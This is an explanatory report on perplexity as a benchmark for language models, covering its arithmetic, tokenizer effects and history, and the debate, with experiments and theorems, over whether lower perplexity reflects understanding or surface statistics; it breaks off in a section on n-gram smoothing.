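# Perplexity as a language-model benchmark, and whether it rewards surface statistics over understanding

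## What is perplexity, and how is it used as a benchmark?

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word of a passage, and perplexity summarises how much probability it gave to the words that actually came next. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Speech-recognition researchers introduced the measure in the 1970s, and developers have since used it to compare models ranging from tables of word counts to large neural networks. It takes little compute, works on almost any text, and needs no answer key. A long-standing objection is that a model can predict text well by using which words tend to follow others, without necessarily understanding the text or helping anyone solve a problem.

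### Log loss and perplexity

Language models handle text in tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, averaged over the text. For a text of N tokens t₁ … t_N:

log loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

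perplexity = e^(log loss)

A token's log loss is measured in nats with the natural logarithm and in bits with base 2; one nat is about 1.44 bits. The loss is 0 for a token to which the model gave probability 1, 0.69 nats for a probability of one half, and 6.9 nats for one in a thousand. A single token with probability zero makes the whole score infinite, so developers design language models never to give any token zero probability.

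A small model shows the arithmetic. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook, count word pairs in 9,332 sentences from a restaurant-information system in Berkeley and predict each word from the one before it. For "I want English food" their probabilities give these losses:

| Token | Probability | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| want | 0.33 | 1.11 |
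| English | 0.0011 | 6.81 |
| food | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| end of sentence | 0.68 | 0.39 |

The losses add up to 10.39 nats, or 2.08 per token, so the perplexity is e^2.08, or about 8. The word "English" accounts for two thirds of the loss, and replacing it with "Chinese" lowers the perplexity to about 5.6. The grammar is the same in both sentences, but the perplexity differs because the system's users asked for Chinese food more often, a regularity that Jurafsky and Martin call cultural rather than linguistic.

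### An effective number of choices

A perplexity of 8 means the model did as well, on average, as if it had faced eight equally likely options at every step. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 1,446 words of the restaurant vocabulary would have a perplexity of 1,446. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a language of three colour words. If each colour has probability one third, any text in the language has perplexity 3. If the model gives red 0.8 and the other two colours 0.1 each, the text "red red red red blue" has perplexity 1.89, although three words are still possible at each position.

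(This is not the same thing as accuracy. An event with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has a perplexity of 1.38, while someone who always bets on the likelier outcome wins nine times in ten.)

A model's log loss on a long text estimates the cross-entropy between the source of the text and the model. Cross-entropy cannot fall below the entropy of the source, which is the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect predictor. The difference between cross-entropy and entropy is the model's error. The estimate assumes that the statistics of the source stay constant over time. The statistics of natural language change, so the estimate is approximate for real text.

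A model's log loss also measures how well it can compress text. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for an event of probability p, so a model's total log loss in bits is the length to which a compressor built on that model could shrink the text, give or take a small overhead. The sentence about English food takes 15 bits under the restaurant model, while a code that treated all 1,446 words as equally likely would use more than 52.

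### Tokenizers and bits per byte

Perplexity per token depends on how the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, does its cutting. Longer tokens leave the model with fewer predictions to make, each of them harder. Jurafsky and Martin therefore allow a comparison of perplexities only between models with identical vocabularies. Bits per byte gets round the restriction by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes B in the text, which is the same for every tokenizer:

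bits per byte = (N / B) × log loss / ln 2

In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) preferred bits per byte for their 825 GiB collection of mostly English text. The tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-2 produces 0.29335 tokens per byte on this text, or one token for every 3.4 bytes, so a perplexity of 10 per token is equivalent to 0.97 bits per byte. If another model made exactly the same predictions about the text but used a tokenizer that produced 0.25 tokens per byte, its perplexity per token would be 14.9, while its bits per byte would still be 0.97.

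Older work often reports perplexity per word, which is larger still. To convert bits per byte to word-level perplexity, *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) multiplies by the average number of bytes per word, then raises 2 to that power. At six bytes per word, the model in the example has a word-level perplexity of about 58. A perplexity is therefore close to meaningless without its unit. According to *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), lm-eval, a common evaluation program, reports word-level perplexity, byte-level perplexity and bits per byte.

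Bits per byte is not fully independent of the tokenizer, though many papers describe it that way. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) scored untrained models that give every token the same probability. If the measure were neutral, these models would all tie, since none has learned anything. On English web text, however, the score was best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens and worse with smaller or larger ones. This happens because developers build vocabularies by turning common strings into single tokens, so giving every token equal probability still favours common text. Bits per byte does correctly measure which pairing of tokenizer and model encodes a text in the fewest bits, and the problem does not arise between models that share a tokenizer.

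### From a guessing game to scaling laws

The measure predates today's language models. Claude Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), estimated the entropy of English using a person instead of a model. The subject guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, and Shannon supplied the right letter after each wrong guess. In one passage of 129 letters and spaces, the subject guessed 89 correctly. Such predictions can compress the text. Shannon observed that the record of correct guesses, together with the missed letters, contains as much information as the passage itself, because an identical twin of the subject would make the same guesses and could rebuild the text from it.

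In another experiment, the subject guessed each letter until getting it right, and Shannon used the number of guesses to derive bounds on the entropy of English. When the subject knew the preceding 100 letters, the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, compared with about 4 bits for someone who knows only how frequent each letter is. These bounds correspond to a perplexity between 1.5 and 2.5, which is the effective number of choices out of 27 symbols. The figures are rough, and Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019) point out in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* that Shannon used a single subject.

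The word "perplexity" came from Fred Jelinek's speech-recognition group at IBM, which wanted to measure how hard a recognition task was. Jelinek and colleagues (1977) proposed perplexity as a better measure of "equivalent choice" than vocabulary size or the number of words that can follow each word, both of which they showed to be inadequate with counterexamples. They acknowledged that perplexity had weaknesses too. Two of the tasks in their table have vocabularies of about 1,000 words but word perplexities of 21.11 and 6.41.

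Perplexity began as a way to describe tasks. It becomes a benchmark for models when an evaluator compares different models on the same text. On 1.5 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, Jurafsky and Martin report a perplexity of 962 for a model that uses only word frequencies, 170 for one that also uses the previous word, and 109 for one that uses the previous two.

For years, researchers usually compared models on the Penn Treebank. The version they used had about a million words, all in lower case, and a vocabulary of only 10,000 words. In *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*, Merity, Xiong and colleagues (2016) ranked published models on it by perplexity, from 141.2 for a model that counts five-word sequences down to 70.9 for their own neural network. They also thought the corpus was unrealistic and built WikiText-103 to replace it. The new corpus has 103 million words of training text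 from Wikipedia articles that editors had rated "Good" or "Featured", with 60 more articles for testing. The articles are whole and in order, so a model can predict words better by using a name that appeared several paragraphs earlier.

The Pile widened the range of text. Its 22 parts include medical papers, court opinions, computer code, film subtitles and chat logs. Gao and colleagues set aside 0.1 percent of the data for validation and the same amount for testing, over a gigabyte each. Researchers still use both the Pile and WikiText-103. *Byte Language Models* (2026) measures bits per byte on 18,523 documents, some of them from these two corpora, that the developers of the OLMo 3 model had used for validation.

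Log loss gained its present standing, though, because it improves predictably with scale. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that it falls as a power law in model size, the amount of training data and the computation used in training, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives small exponents, 0.076 for model size and 0.095 for data. Doubling a model's size thus lowers its log loss by about 5 percent, which at a loss of 2.5 nats would take perplexity from 12.2 to 10.7. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues refined the law with a formula whose constant term remains at any scale. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) identifies that constant with the entropy of the text, the quantity Shannon was trying to estimate.

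It remains unclear why the decline in log loss should follow a power law, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025). Developers can still use the pattern to forecast a large model's log loss by training a few small ones, before paying to train the large one. How well log loss predicts a model's usefulness is a separate question.

### The model does not write the text it is scored on

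In a perplexity test, the evaluation software gives the model a text written by people and records, at each position, the probability the model assigned to the token that comes next. It then adds that token to the context, even if the model would have chosen another, so the model never generates any of the text. Shannon's subject likewise continued from the correct text after a wrong guess.

This means the test takes little compute. It also makes the test more lenient, because the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. When a model writes out a calculation, a wrong digit in the second line can make everything after it wrong. In a perplexity test, the same mistake adds a few nats to the total loss, but the model then predicts the rest with the correct digit in its context.

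The test text has to be new to the model. If test sentences were in the training data, the model gives them artificially high probabilities, a problem known as contamination. Contamination is hard to rule out in very large corpora. Gao and colleagues removed duplicate documents from the Pile but still warn that some may appear in both the training and test portions.

Every token also counts equally in the average, so a comma has the same weight as a number essential to an argument, and commas are much more common. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark that measures perplexity separately on hundreds of kinds of text, warns that frequent strings can dominate both perplexity and bits per byte and hide subtler differences on other strings.

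### What task benchmarks ask for

Task benchmarks score answers. Four of them matter most for the comparison with perplexity.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) tests factual knowledge and reasoning with four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. The score is the percentage of correct answers, and random guessing scores about 25%. The model doesn't have to write anything here either. In the standard procedures that Schaeffer and Koyejo describe, the software appends each option's letter, or its full text, to the question and counts the one to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer.

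GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that each take two to eight steps of arithmetic. The model writes out its working, and the evaluator compares the final number with the answer key.

BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) is a set of 23 tasks on which earlier language models scored below the average human rater, such as tracking objects through a series of swaps and evaluating logical expressions. Evaluators commonly ask the model to reason step by step before it answers.

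IFEval (Instruction-Following Evaluation) has 541 prompts with instructions that a simple program can check, such as a minimum length or a keyword that must appear at least three times. The score does not measure any other aspect of the response's quality.

Even when a task score and log loss use the same probabilities, as on MMLU, one can change while the other stays the same. Schaeffer and Koyejo ran their untrained models on MMLU with option letters. Accuracy was 22.95 percent at every vocabulary size, because the models always picked the first option, while the log loss on the correct letter ranged from 4.34 to 10.00 bits per byte. They split the log loss on a correct answer into three parts, which come from responding with one of the listed options at all, choosing the right option, and using the exact wording. Accuracy depends only on which option the model chooses.

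The choice of benchmark also depends on the type of model. A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Given a question, it may answer or continue with four more questions, since web pages contain both. Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further on requests paired with good responses, and then usually on human ratings or automatic checks of its output. Perplexity suits base models because their training consists of lowering log loss. The later training shifts probability from what people typically write towards what makes a helpful reply, so perplexity on a Wikipedia article no longer tracks what the developers were trying to improve. Evaluators can test a base model on MMLU, GSM8K or BBH by placing a few solved examples before the question, but IFEval makes little sense without instruction tuning. Setting a base model's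 perplexity beside its tuned successor's IFEval score compares two different models.

### Surface statistics, recall and problem solving

There is no agreed test for understanding, so the objection to perplexity needs terms that an experiment can get hold of.

Surface statistics describe which tokens tend to follow which others, and a model can use them without representing what the text is about. In the restaurant corpus, "to" follows "want" about two times in three, so a table of counts can help predict "to" without representing anything about wanting.

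Recall is producing an answer by matching the input to text seen in training or held in a datastore, a collection of text that the system searches while it runs. For example, a model is recalling the answer to a GSM8K problem if it gets the problem right because the solution was on a web page in its training data.

This report uses problem solving as a stand-in for understanding. Problem solving means producing a correct answer that has to be worked out from the input. If an evaluator changes the quantities in a problem so that the old answer no longer fits, a model that still answers correctly has worked out at least part of the answer. Problem solving is narrower than understanding, since a reader can understand a poem with no problem to solve, but experiments can measure it.

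A single correct answer could often have come from either recall or problem solving, and many real questions need both. Recall isn't a defect in itself, since nobody can work out the date of a battle, for example, from the wording of the question.

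## Can a model lower its perplexity without understanding more?

OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, argued that better prediction should bring more understanding in a March 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive (transcribed by Alan D. Thompson in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). In his example, a model has a whole detective novel in its context, up to the point on the last page where the detective is about to name the culprit, and must predict the name. Word counts are little help, because every suspect's name has already appeared many times. A model that reliably predicted the name in new novels would have to draw on the clues.

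Sutskever's general claim was that text is a "projection of the world", so a network that compresses text very well ends up representing the process that produced it. NVIDIA's summary of the talk, *AI Opener* (2023), includes the same claim. One of his examples was a small network that OpenAI had trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked whether a review was positive or negative. The other was that networks trained only on text treat red as closer to orange than to blue. Prediction can evidently lead a network to represent more than word order, but these examples don't establish how much it has to represent to reach a given perplexity.

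Detective stories make an awkward test in practice. *WHODUNIT* (2025), a benchmark for identifying the culprits in such stories, includes Arthur Conan Doyle's *A Case of Identity*. Copies of that story are all over the internet, so a model might recall that the culprit is James Windibank instead of working it out.

### Othello without a board

A board game gives experimenters more control, because they know exactly what produced the text. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a GPT-style network on transcripts of Othello games. Each move was a token naming one of 60 squares, and the network's only task was to predict the next move. The training data didn't include the rules or indicate that the squares form a grid.

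In Othello, a move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can flip many times in a game, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

Li and colleagues trained one version of the network, called Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 5.17 percent for a version trained on a much smaller collection of human championship games and 93.29 percent for an untrained network. To check whether the network had memorised games, they retrained it without any game that began with a particular opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on games it had never encountered was still 0.02 percent.

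They then tested whether the network's internal activations encoded the state of the board. They used probes, which are small classifiers, trained to predict from those activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe was wrong about 1.7 percent of the time on the network trained with random games, compared with about 26 percent on an untrained network.

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also intervened. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched a board with one disc changed, then checked whether the network predicted the legal moves for that altered board. Across 1,000 positions, it averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when its original predictions were scored against the altered board. The intervention worked even in 1,000 positions that legal play can never reach, where the average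 fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No transcript could have contained those positions, so stored move sequences can hardly explain this result.

Later work mostly confirmed the finding and simplified it. Li and colleagues had needed a nonlinear probe, since linear ones were wrong at least 20 percent of the time. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a linear probe is enough if it labels discs as "mine" or "yours" for the player to move, instead of black or white. Simple vector arithmetic on these representations could control the network's predictions. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learn the board layout.

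However, *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) cites investigations showing that Othello-GPT also relies on a variety of brittle heuristics, so its model of the board only partly explains its predictions.

### Valid turns on an impossible map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a much larger gap between good prediction and a coherent picture of the world. They trained networks on directions for taxi journeys through Manhattan, written as sequences of turns such as "East, North". Nearly 100 percent of the predicted turns were legal, and a probe could recover the current intersection more than 90 percent of the time. By the standards of the first Othello experiments, these results showed that the networks had learned the map.

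Vafa and colleagues then tested consistency. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible after both. A network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1, and one trained on random walks through the city scored 0.50. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the second network's directions, they found streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets.

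This incoherence made the network trained on shortest routes less reliable when its turns were changed. It normally produced valid directions for 99 percent of journeys. That fell to 66 percent when the researchers replaced 1 percent of its turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability, and to 6 percent when they replaced 10 percent. The network trained on random walks still produced valid directions for at least 99 percent of journeys with 10 percent of its turns replaced.

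The same contrast appeared in Othello. On Vafa and colleagues' tests, the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well, while the version trained on championship games usually treated two openings that lead to the same board as different. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes the difference to the training data, which determine how much of the world's structure a model has to learn. Random games and random walks include unusual positions and routes that experts and taxi drivers avoid. Most human writing is more like the championship games, since it covers the parts of the world that people thought worth describing.

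### The octopus

The Othello and Manhattan experiments rest on the assumption that representing the board or the map would count as some kind of understanding. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, had already argued that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and the communicative intent it can evoke, where the intent is about something outside language. Understanding an expression means recovering that intent, which they argue a system cannot do if it receives only form.

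"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) illustrates its argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

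Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never encountered a coconut or a rope, but B used to answer similar messages with praise, so it sends praise. A is satisfied, though only because A supplies the meaning. Finally A, chased by an angry bear, asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. At this point, according to Bender and Koller, the octopus fails. (They put A's question to OpenAI's GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!")

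Two shorter thought experiments don't require practical reasoning. In one, a model learns from all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without ever receiving a program's input or output, and must predict what a program will print. In the other, a model learns from English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs, and must count the jumping dogs in a picture. Bender and Koller agree that these tests are ridiculous and unfair, but argue that this is because the training data lack something that every competent user of the language has.

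Several replies concern the definition of meaning. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) accepts the argument under some mainstream definitions but not all. According to *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025), the answer is no if meaning is reference, the link between a word and the thing it stands for. It may be yes if meaning includes what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called sense, roughly the way an expression presents the thing it refers to.

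According to other replies, text carries more information about the world than the octopus story suggests. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) cites evidence that a mapping can connect a language model's word vectors with a vision model's image vectors well enough to retrieve the right visual concept from text. This supports the idea behind Sutskever's remark about colours, that relations between words can mirror relations between things. Bender and Koller would probably call this a reflection of meaning, which they agree language models do learn. Someone also has to find the mapping, and testing it requires access to both words and pictures.

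In reply, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* that a model that has learned the distribution of its training text perfectly contains enough information to decide which sentences entail which. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The proof assumes that writers follow basic principles of communication, such as not wasting words. A writer who has just said that all the guests left early has little reason to add that some of them did, so entailment affects which sentences occur together. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) describes a test based on this result that uses only the probabilities of sentences and pairs of sentences. If judging entailment is all there is to semantics, prediction can in principle supply it. That is a large assumption, and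 real writers do repeat themselves, contrary to what the proof assumes.

*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects to the octopus story itself, arguing that an octopus that joins a conversation out of loneliness must already have some concept of communication and some wish to take part in it. It agrees that no language model can carry out instructions in the physical world by itself, but argues that a model could in principle master language much as a person does.

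The bear example has held up less well than the rest of the argument, because current assistants can readily suggest how to use sticks to fend off a bear. Strictly speaking, though, these assistants fall outside the argument's scope, because developers now train models on images, human ratings and the results of running code as well as text. Bender and Koller exempted systems with this kind of additional data, and conceded that even the unit tests in GitHub's Java code give partial access to meaning.

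The octopus predicts the telegraph traffic very well, so its perplexity on that traffic would be low. Bender and Koller expect it to fail only when A says something new, and if that happens once in many years of chat, the failure will hardly affect the average.

### Frequency times penalty

A little arithmetic shows how the detective argument and the octopus argument can both hold. The excess of a model's log loss over the entropy of the text is a sum over the different contexts c in which a token can occur:

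excess log loss = Σ f(c) × d(c)

Here f(c) is the share of all tokens that occur in context c, and d(c) is the penalty in that context, the average number of extra nats the model loses compared with a perfect predictor.

For a perfect predictor the sum is zero, so the penalty must be zero in every context that occurs. Such a model has to capture whatever the text depends on, such as the position of the discs, a digit carried in addition or the identity of the murderer. Sutskever's argument is sound for this limiting case. Vafa and colleagues proved a version of it for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules. They showed that a model that always allows every legal next token and no others has recovered the whole world.

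Nothing similar follows for an almost perfect model. Failing in a context raises the average log loss by the context's frequency times the penalty, so a failure in a rare enough context adds almost nothing. Vafa and colleagues give an example in which players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A model that gives every column a probability of one seventh, whatever has happened so far, has no information about the board. Yet all of its moves are legal in more than 99 percent of the possible positions, because a move is illegal only when a column is full. If the test positions are drawn uniformly from all possible positions and the real players choose at random among the open columns, the model's excess log loss is at most 0.01 × ln 7, or about 0.02 nats.

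The same arithmetic applies to ordinary text. Suppose a model has an average loss of 2.0 nats on a 1,000-token passage, which is a perplexity of 7.39. Ten of the tokens require reasoning, and the model assigns each of them a probability of 0.25, for a loss of 1.39 nats each. One improved model assigns all ten a probability of 1. Another does no better on those ten but lowers the loss by half a nat on each of 200 routine tokens, such as function words and the ends of stock phrases.

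| Model | Total saving in nats | Average loss in nats | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 2.000 | 7.39 |
| Solves the 10 reasoning tokens | 13.9 | 1.986 | 7.29 |
| Saves 0.5 nats on 200 routine tokens | 100 | 1.900 | 6.69 |

The improvement on routine tokens lowers the loss about seven times as much as the improvement on reasoning tokens. If the ten reasoning tokens were the steps of one calculation, the original model would have had about one chance in a million of sampling them all correctly, and the first improved model would always get them right. That lowers its perplexity by 0.10. The second model's perplexity falls by 0.70, though it is no better at the calculation. Its improvement might come from better statistics of common phrases, or from a component that looks up similar passages, as in a kNN-LM.

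Working out the culprit before the detective names them lowers perplexity even less. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, a model that goes from guessing evenly among six suspects to being certain saves 1.79 nats once. If its average loss is 2.0 nats per token, its perplexity falls from 7.3891 to 7.3889.

These examples rest on the assumption that each piece of understanding helps predict very few tokens, but it often helps with more. A model that has identified the murderer can also better predict the confession, the arrest and perhaps the nervous behaviour in chapter four. Gains on routine text also run out eventually, because even common words have some entropy that no model can remove. A developer whose model already predicts stock phrases about as well as possible has to find further gains elsewhere. The arithmetic therefore shows that a single perplexity figure can't distinguish better surface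 statistics from better understanding, but it doesn't show that surface statistics are usually the source of falling perplexity.

### A wrong copy with a perplexity near 1

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) formalized the averaging problem as a theorem in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. Their result concerns the Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models.

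The task is to copy a string of bits. Given 01010 and a stop symbol, the model should output 01010. The theorem rests on the following assumptions:

- The model is a decoder-only Transformer, which reads from left to right, and its way of encoding positions is "compact", a mathematical condition that most methods in common use satisfy.
- It always outputs the bit it considers most likely.
- There is an endless bitstring, call it α, of which the model can correctly copy the first N bits for every N. It gives each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than one half.
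- The software keeps every probability above some tiny minimum, so no single mistake costs an infinite loss.

The proof builds on an earlier continuity theorem by Pasten and colleagues. If two inputs have the same length and the same last symbol, and differ in a small enough fraction of positions, a Transformer of this kind gives nearly the same output probabilities for both. The proof applies this to the first N bits of α and a string β that differs from them in one bit. When N is large, one bit is such a small fraction of the string that the model's probabilities hardly change, so it outputs the bits of α when it should copy β.

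The wrong copy differs from the right answer in a single bit. The loss on that bit may be large, but it is bounded, and the average divides it by N. As N grows, the log loss on β approaches the log loss on α. If the model copies α with complete certainty, the log loss on β approaches zero and its perplexity approaches 1, the best possible score. For example, if the model assigns the flipped bit a probability of one in a thousand and predicts the other 999 bits with certainty, its perplexity is about 1.007.

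(Veličković and colleagues feed the model its own output as it copies, whereas an ordinary perplexity test supplies the correct text. For a copy with one mistake, the two procedures differ by one bit of context.)

The theorem matters for training because developers train a language model by adjusting it in whatever direction lowers the log loss. If the loss on β is close to zero, the adjustment is also close to zero, so training on β hardly corrects the error.

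Veličković and colleagues tested the prediction on a small Transformer trained only to copy and on Gemma 3 4B, one of Google's general-purpose language models. The first string was all zeros, and the second was the same except for a 1 at the end. As the strings got longer, both models behaved much as the theorem predicts. Their output probabilities and log losses for the two strings converged, while the probability of the final 1 collapsed. Gemma's results were noisy, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of the line or of its turn too early, but the trend was still visible.

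The theorem shows only that, for a long enough string, there is at least one input that the model gets wrong in a way that barely raises perplexity. It doesn't estimate how often such inputs occur in real text. It also counts a copy as wrong if a single bit is wrong, a standard that suits account numbers, passwords and computer code much better than summaries, where one odd word rarely matters. Some of the problem also comes from averaging over every token, which variants such as LongPPL avoid by scoring only selected tokens.

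### The price of confidence

Averaging isn't the only difficulty. Even for a single yes-or-no question, log loss depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Veličković and colleagues consider a model that always gives its preferred answer the same probability c and is right a fraction a of the time. Its log loss is:

log loss = −a × ln c − (1 − a) × ln(1 − c)

The first term is the cost of correct answers and the second is the cost of wrong ones. A few cases show what this does to a ranking:

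| Accuracy | Confidence | Log loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.673 |
| 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.935 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.551 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.500 |

The model with accuracy 0.7 and confidence 0.95 answers more questions correctly than the model with accuracy 0.6, but its log loss is much higher, and higher even than the 0.693 of a coin flip. Nearly all of that loss comes from the 30 percent of questions where it gave the right answer a probability of only 0.05.

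An evaluator who chooses by perplexity can also make the opposite error and pick the less accurate model. A model that is right 90 percent of the time but gives its answers a probability of only 0.6 has a higher perplexity than one that is right 80 percent of the time and gives its answers a probability of 0.8.

Veličković and colleagues draw these trade-offs as curves of equal perplexity. They start from a model with a given accuracy and confidence, raise the confidence, and solve for the accuracy that would leave the log loss unchanged. Any model below the curve has a worse perplexity than the original, even if it is more accurate. If the model in the first row of the table had a confidence of 0.95, it would need an accuracy of about 0.79 to keep the same perplexity. As confidence approaches 1, so does the required accuracy.

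It is debatable whether this is a defect in perplexity. A model that is wrong 30 percent of the time at 95 percent confidence misleads anyone who relies on its probabilities, and its log loss should be higher for that. The model in the table's third row has the same accuracy, but its confidence of 0.7 matches that accuracy, and its log loss is lower than that of the model in the first row. A developer can often get from the second row to the third by rescaling the probabilities, without changing any answers. But an evaluator who only wants to know which model gets more answers right should measure accuracy directly.

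To see how often the rankings disagree in practice, Veličković and colleagues trained a small Transformer to compute parity, meaning whether a bitstring has an odd or even number of ones. The rule is simple, but Transformers have trouble applying it to strings longer than those they trained on. The researchers saved a copy of the model every 100 steps for 5,000 steps and compared the copies' log losses with their scores on the task.

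On new strings of up to 16 bits, the length used in training, log loss predicted the task score very well. The correlation between them was −0.94, where −1 would mean that lower loss always went with a proportionally higher score. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, so copies with a higher loss tended to score better. The copy with the best score had one of the worst log losses. It was also among the most confident, which fits the formula, because it made few mistakes but each one added a lot to its loss.

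Veličković and colleagues conclude that the danger is greatest when the test differs from the training data. That's plausible, although their evidence comes from one small model and one artificial task. The binary formula is more general, since it holds for any model and any yes-or-no question, but real models vary their confidence from question to question. Ordinary text also has many acceptable continuations at most positions. A broad perplexity test on text like the model's training data is closer to the 16-bit case than to the 128-bit one.

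### Scoring text that a model has written

All of these tests score a model on text that people or a simple program produced. Researchers who work on diffusion language models often score text that the model itself produced instead. These models start from a fully masked or noisy passage and refine many positions at once, rather than writing from left to right. This makes it impractical to compute the exact probability they assign to a given text, so their ordinary perplexity can only be roughly bounded.

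As a substitute, researchers have the model generate text and measure another model's perplexity on it, which is called generative perplexity. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026), for example, uses the large version of GPT-2 as the scorer and reports that people tend to find text with lower scores more fluent. It also warns that repetitive text can score well.

Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show that a model can lower its generative perplexity by producing less varied text. In an ordinary perplexity test, the entropy of the text is the same for every model, so a lower score can only mean a smaller error. In the generative version, the entropy is that of the generator's own output, which the generator can reduce. The best possible strategy is to output the scorer's single most probable passage every time, which achieves a lower score than reproducing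 the scorer's own distribution exactly.

Researchers usually guard against this by also reporting how varied the words are within each sample, a figure known as unigram entropy. Franca and Tong built four generators to defeat both measures at once. None of them involves any training. One simply lists the 400 most common tokens of a corpus in order of frequency and starts again when it reaches the end. Its output begins with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to" and "of". On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, it compares with real text and trained models as follows:

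| Source of the text | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| CoBit-M (diffusion model) | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.307 |
| List of 400 common tokens | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |
| Plaid (diffusion model) | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 |
| Ordinary left-to-right model | 35.3 | 5.58 | 0.925 |

MAUVE measures how closely a whole collection of generated text resembles real text, with 1 as the best score. The list does very badly on MAUVE, but it beats Plaid and the ordinary language model on generative perplexity and has the highest unigram entropy of all. Its perplexity is probably low because each 1,024-token sample goes through the list more than twice, so GPT-2 can predict the later repetitions by copying the first. On a second corpus, of short news passages, a 64-token list had a generative perplexity of 29.4, compared with 56.9 for real text.

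The trained models show milder forms of the same problem. Among the twelve, CoBit-M had the lowest generative perplexity on OpenWebText but came last on a set of six measures that compare generated text with real text. With more refinement steps, its generative perplexity fell further, but its output became less like real text because its samples became more alike.

Ordinary perplexity can't be gamed this way, because the evaluator supplies the text. The list of common tokens would score terribly at predicting real web pages. Generative perplexity is much less trustworthy, and Franca and Tong prefer to have a strong language model compare samples in pairs. Three of the four judges they tried ranked all four untrained generators below every trained model, and the best judge's rankings agreed moderately well with those of nine human readers (a correlation of 0.67). They recommend also reporting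 diversity, because a judge that looks at one sample at a time cannot penalise a model for writing the same good paragraph every time.

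## How do word counts and retrieval lower perplexity?

The oldest language models consist almost entirely of counts. An n-gram model assumes that the next token depends only on the n − 1 tokens before it, and estimates each token's probability from how often it followed those tokens in a corpus:

p(w | h) = C(h, w) / C(h)

Here the history h is the last n − 1 tokens, C(h) is the number of times h occurs in the corpus, and C(h, w) is the number of times token w comes right after it. Suppose "an impact on the" occurs ten times, followed six times by "economy", three times by "game" and once by "district". A 5-gram model then gives these words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, using only surface statistics.

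### Sequences that never occurred

Every other word gets a probability of zero, so if the test text continues with "climate", the model's perplexity is infinite. Longer histories make this more likely. They predict well when they have occurred in the training text, but most long sequences in a new text have not. N-gram models therefore reserve some probability for unseen continuations, which is called smoothing.

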